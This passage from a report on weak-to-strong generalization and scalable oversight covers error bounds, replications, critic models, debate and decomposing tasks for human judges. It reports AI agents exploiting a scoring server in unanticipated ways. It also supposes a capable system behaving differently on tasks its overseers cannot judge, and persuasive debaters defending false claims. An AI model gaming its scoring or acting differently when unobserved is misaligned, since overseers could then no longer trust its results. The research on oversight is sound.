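Suppose the teacher mislabels a share $e$ of the examples in a class, which must be less than half, and the student disagrees with a share $d$ of the labels. Let $c$ measure how well the correctly labelled examples connect to the wrongly labelled ones. If a large group contains half of the correctly labelled examples, for instance, its neighbours must include more than $c$ times half of the wrongly labelled ones. When the student always gives neighbours the same label, and $d$ isn't too large, the theorem says:

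$$\text{student's true error} \le d + e\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

If the teacher is wrong on 20% of examples and the student disagrees with 20% of the teacher's labels, the student is wrong on at most 13% of examples when $c$ is 0.9. When $c$ is 0.5, the limit is 25%, so the student may be worse than the teacher. A more general version of the result allows the student to label some neighbours differently.

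The researchers tested this on real reviews, using paraphrases as neighbours:

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated $c$ | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Teacher's error | 11% | 33% |
| Student's error, worst of five runs | 4% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the mistakes on negative reviews but, on balance, none on positive ones, as the theory suggested. The experiment was small, and the method for estimating $c$ may miss the worst-connected groups.

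The student also learned to label reviews that the teacher had left blank, with an error of 16% on negative reviews and 29% on positive ones, much better than guessing. Annotators who can't judge a proof might therefore do better to skip it than to guess, if the reward model can detect its similarity to proofs they can judge. Similar items don't help if their labels are wrong too. In the earlier example, annotators misjudged most pairs about statistics, so the posts most similar to a statistics post would mostly have wrong labels.

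### Gain from failing to fit the teacher

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measure the improvement by how badly the student fits its teacher's labels, which they call the misfit. Their theorem covers tasks where the label is a number and the error is squared:

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{teacher's error} - \text{misfit}$$

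An invented case shows how it works. The true score of a summary is twice the value of some feature, which is −1, 0 and 1 for three summaries. The student can only give scores in proportion to that feature, and it fits the teacher's scores as closely as it can:

| | True score | Teacher's score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary 1 | −2 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Summary 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Summary 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |

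The teacher's total squared error is 2. The squared differences between student and teacher add up to 1.5, which leaves 0.5 as the student's true error. The student couldn't reproduce the teacher's mistake on summary 2, because its score there has to be a multiple of zero and the teacher's score was 1. But the teacher also spread the scores too narrowly, and the student could copy that mistake, so it gave 1.5 where the true score was 2.

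The proof is a version of Pythagoras' theorem. The student is the scoring rule closest to the teacher among all those it can express. Suppose the truth is also one of those rules, and any blend of two of them is another. Then the angle at the student between the teacher and the truth is at least 90 degrees, because otherwise moving the student towards the truth would bring it closer to the teacher. The squared distance from teacher to truth is therefore at least the sum of the squared distances from student to teacher and from student to truth.

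These conditions hold when developers train only the last layer of a model whose internal features can express the truth. If the features can only approximate the truth, the guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on the size of the error. Training every layer generally breaks the condition about blends, though Charikar and colleagues found that the pattern still held at least roughly in some of these cases.

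Misfit between a student model and its supervisor can accompany a loss of accuracy as well as a gain. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models, so that the better one supervised the worse one, the misfit measured how much accuracy the student lost. The same happened without a swap when they gave both models too little pretraining data, because the simpler model then learned the better features. If a reward model disagrees with a tenth of its annotators' choices, a developer can't tell from that alone whether it has corrected their mistakes or made its own.

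Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extend the result to classification in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*. For students that don't meet the condition about blends, they prove a similar result for mixtures of several models, with an extra error term that vanishes as the number of models grows. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that the weak model must be reasonably accurate and well calibrated, and that the student shouldn't train on the weak model's labels for too long.

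In both theories, the student outperforms its teacher because it can't easily reproduce the teacher's mistakes. But a language model that represents "sounds convincing to people" as clearly as "is correct" could reproduce many human mistakes. The theories therefore give the least reason to expect a model to outperform its annotators where the annotators are most predictably wrong.

### Replications and later attempts

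EleutherAI used openly available models, with a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and an 8-billion-parameter student. The student improved on its supervisor on all 21 language datasets that left room for improvement. Most attempts to increase the gain failed, including training a fresh student on the first student's labels and discarding labels that clashed with the student's internal representations. The blended target did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but its average gain was too uncertain to be convincing. EleutherAI concluded that developers would need a more reliable check than ordinary human labels to verify that a model had generalised correctly.

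Reward models have had particular trouble with new data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports that students trained on weak preference labels could appear successful on the dataset the labels came from but fail on other preference datasets. It proposes that this happens because fine-tuning shifts the student towards features peculiar to the training data. A penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model's representations improved transfer. Failure on new data matters for RLHF because a policy in training keeps producing answers unlike those the annotators labelled. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) addresses the same problem by using several weak supervisors and learning which to trust.

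Another approach is to use weak labels only where the student needs them. Hao Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a classifier to recognise questions the student could already answer, and used the student's own answers as labels for those. This beat competing methods on three benchmarks. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter student gained more from a supervisor of its own size than from one with 1.5 billion parameters. If people are like the smaller supervisor, their labels will become less useful as the gap in skill between them and the models grows.

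The largest reported improvement came from Anthropic in April 2026. Two of its researchers spent a week on four promising methods and recovered 23% of the gap between a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student on a chat dataset. AI agents then worked for five more days, or 800 hours in total, and recovered 97% at a cost of about $18,000. The Decoder reported that the agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, and its headline said that the results "vanished in production".

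The agents could also send their attempts to a server that scored them. Trying many methods and keeping the one with the best score can favour methods that suit one particular test. In a technical post, Anthropic says the agents exploited the scoring in ways its researchers hadn't anticipated, and warns of overfitting to the measure. On a task that nobody can judge, such a server would have no correct answers to score against.

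### Helping annotators judge

Developers can also try to make the annotators more accurate. In an earlier talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike argues that people miss many bugs in a large program but can often confirm one when somebody shows them the faulty line and an input that makes the program fail. A model that points out possible flaws would let people supervise work they couldn't check alone.

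Leike imagines training AI assistants in stages. Annotators first train an assistant on tasks they can judge unaided. They then use it to judge harder tasks and train a better assistant, and repeat the process. Machines would increasingly work out what an output does, while people would decide whether they want it. Leike acknowledges that annotators would soon depend on assistants whose work they couldn't check, and that knowing when to trust them is an unsolved problem. A capable system might also recognise which tasks its overseers can't judge and behave differently on those.

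To measure whether an assistant helps people judge answers, researchers can plant a flaw in a real answer and see whether people find it more often with the assistant than without. Leike credits this design to William Saunders. Researchers need to know only that the altered answer is worse than the original, not how good the original was. In a study of summaries, people who read critiques written by a model found more flaws, both in summaries with planted flaws and in ordinary summaries written by people and by AI. Leike described the effect as fairly subtle. Planted flaws may also be easier to spot than natural ones.

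A later project at OpenAI trained a critic model to find bugs in code. People inserted bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described them, and OpenAI used this material to train the critic through RLHF. The trained critic missed far fewer of the inserted bugs than before. Leike estimated that about 30 times as much pretraining would have given the same improvement. The researchers then asked people to judge whether programs written by a model were correct, without running them. People who used the critic did better on average, but the difference could have been due to chance.

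Critics that find more bugs may also raise more false alarms. Suppose 200 of 1,000 programs have a bug, and a critic flags 90% of those but also 30% of the bug-free ones, raising 180 real alarms and 240 false ones. If annotators believe 95% of the real alarms and 10% of the false ones, they judge 94.7% of the programs correctly. If they believe every alarm, they are right on 74%, which is worse than the 80% they would get by accepting every program. The benefit depends on annotators being able to check each alarm, so a critic adds little if its objections are as hard to judge as the program itself.

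Debate gives the annotator two models that argue for different answers and attack each other's case. A member of Leike's audience said he did something similar when he couldn't follow quantum gravity, by getting two physicists to argue about it. The method depends on false claims being easier to expose than to defend. If a skilled debater can defend a false claim with arguments the annotator can't follow, debate may only make the annotator more confident in that claim.

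OpenAI tested a simpler method related to debate, in which the two sides never answer each other, on school mathematics problems. One model learned to write correct solutions that convinced a small checking model, and another learned to write wrong solutions that convinced it, while the checker learned to tell them apart. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became more accurate and faster as this training went on. When the researchers trained a model only to be correct, people became worse at judging its solutions. However, the model that wrote the easily checked solutions solved far fewer problems than it could have.

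Developers can also break a task into parts that people can judge. Suppose a program has 50 parts, and an annotator judges each part correctly 95% of the time. The annotator has only an 8% chance of judging all 50 correctly. If five annotators vote on each part and their errors are independent, the chance rises to 94%. Pooling judgments can therefore help people supervise something none of them could judge as a whole. But they will miss faults in how the parts fit together unless somebody checks that too.

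### Labels from models and rewards from programs

An AI model can also replace the annotator. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model compares answers using written principles. Burns and colleagues note that the method still begins with a round of ordinary RLHF. The model therefore bases its judgements on the principles and on what it learned from pretraining and earlier human labels. It may know facts that no annotator on the project knows, but it can also pass on errors it picked up from people, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

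*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) builds on work by Tao and Li, who fine-tuned a small model on existing preference labels, had it label new pairs of answers, and trained a larger policy on those labels. This sometimes matched or surpassed training on human labels. Because the small model had learned from many people's labels, it may have removed some of their random errors, as an ordinary reward model does. It didn't necessarily understand the answers better than people did.

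Some tasks, like the games in Karpathy's comparison, need no human judge. For example, a program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant, but that may be much easier than following the proof.

Tests on code are less complete. In the experiment described earlier, which used two simple tests, training made programs more likely to pass the tests but not more likely to be correct. Some questions have no acceptable test. Leike's example is whether an AI agent's plan would harm someone, because letting the agent carry out the plan to find out could cause that harm.

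A model trained with a checkable reward, such as whether a proof is valid or code works, can surpass everyone who worked on it without learning anything from their preferences. Its success at these tasks is therefore not evidence for Touvron and colleagues' claim about RLHF. To show that human preferences contributed, developers would need to compare models trained with and without them, as they would for persuasion.
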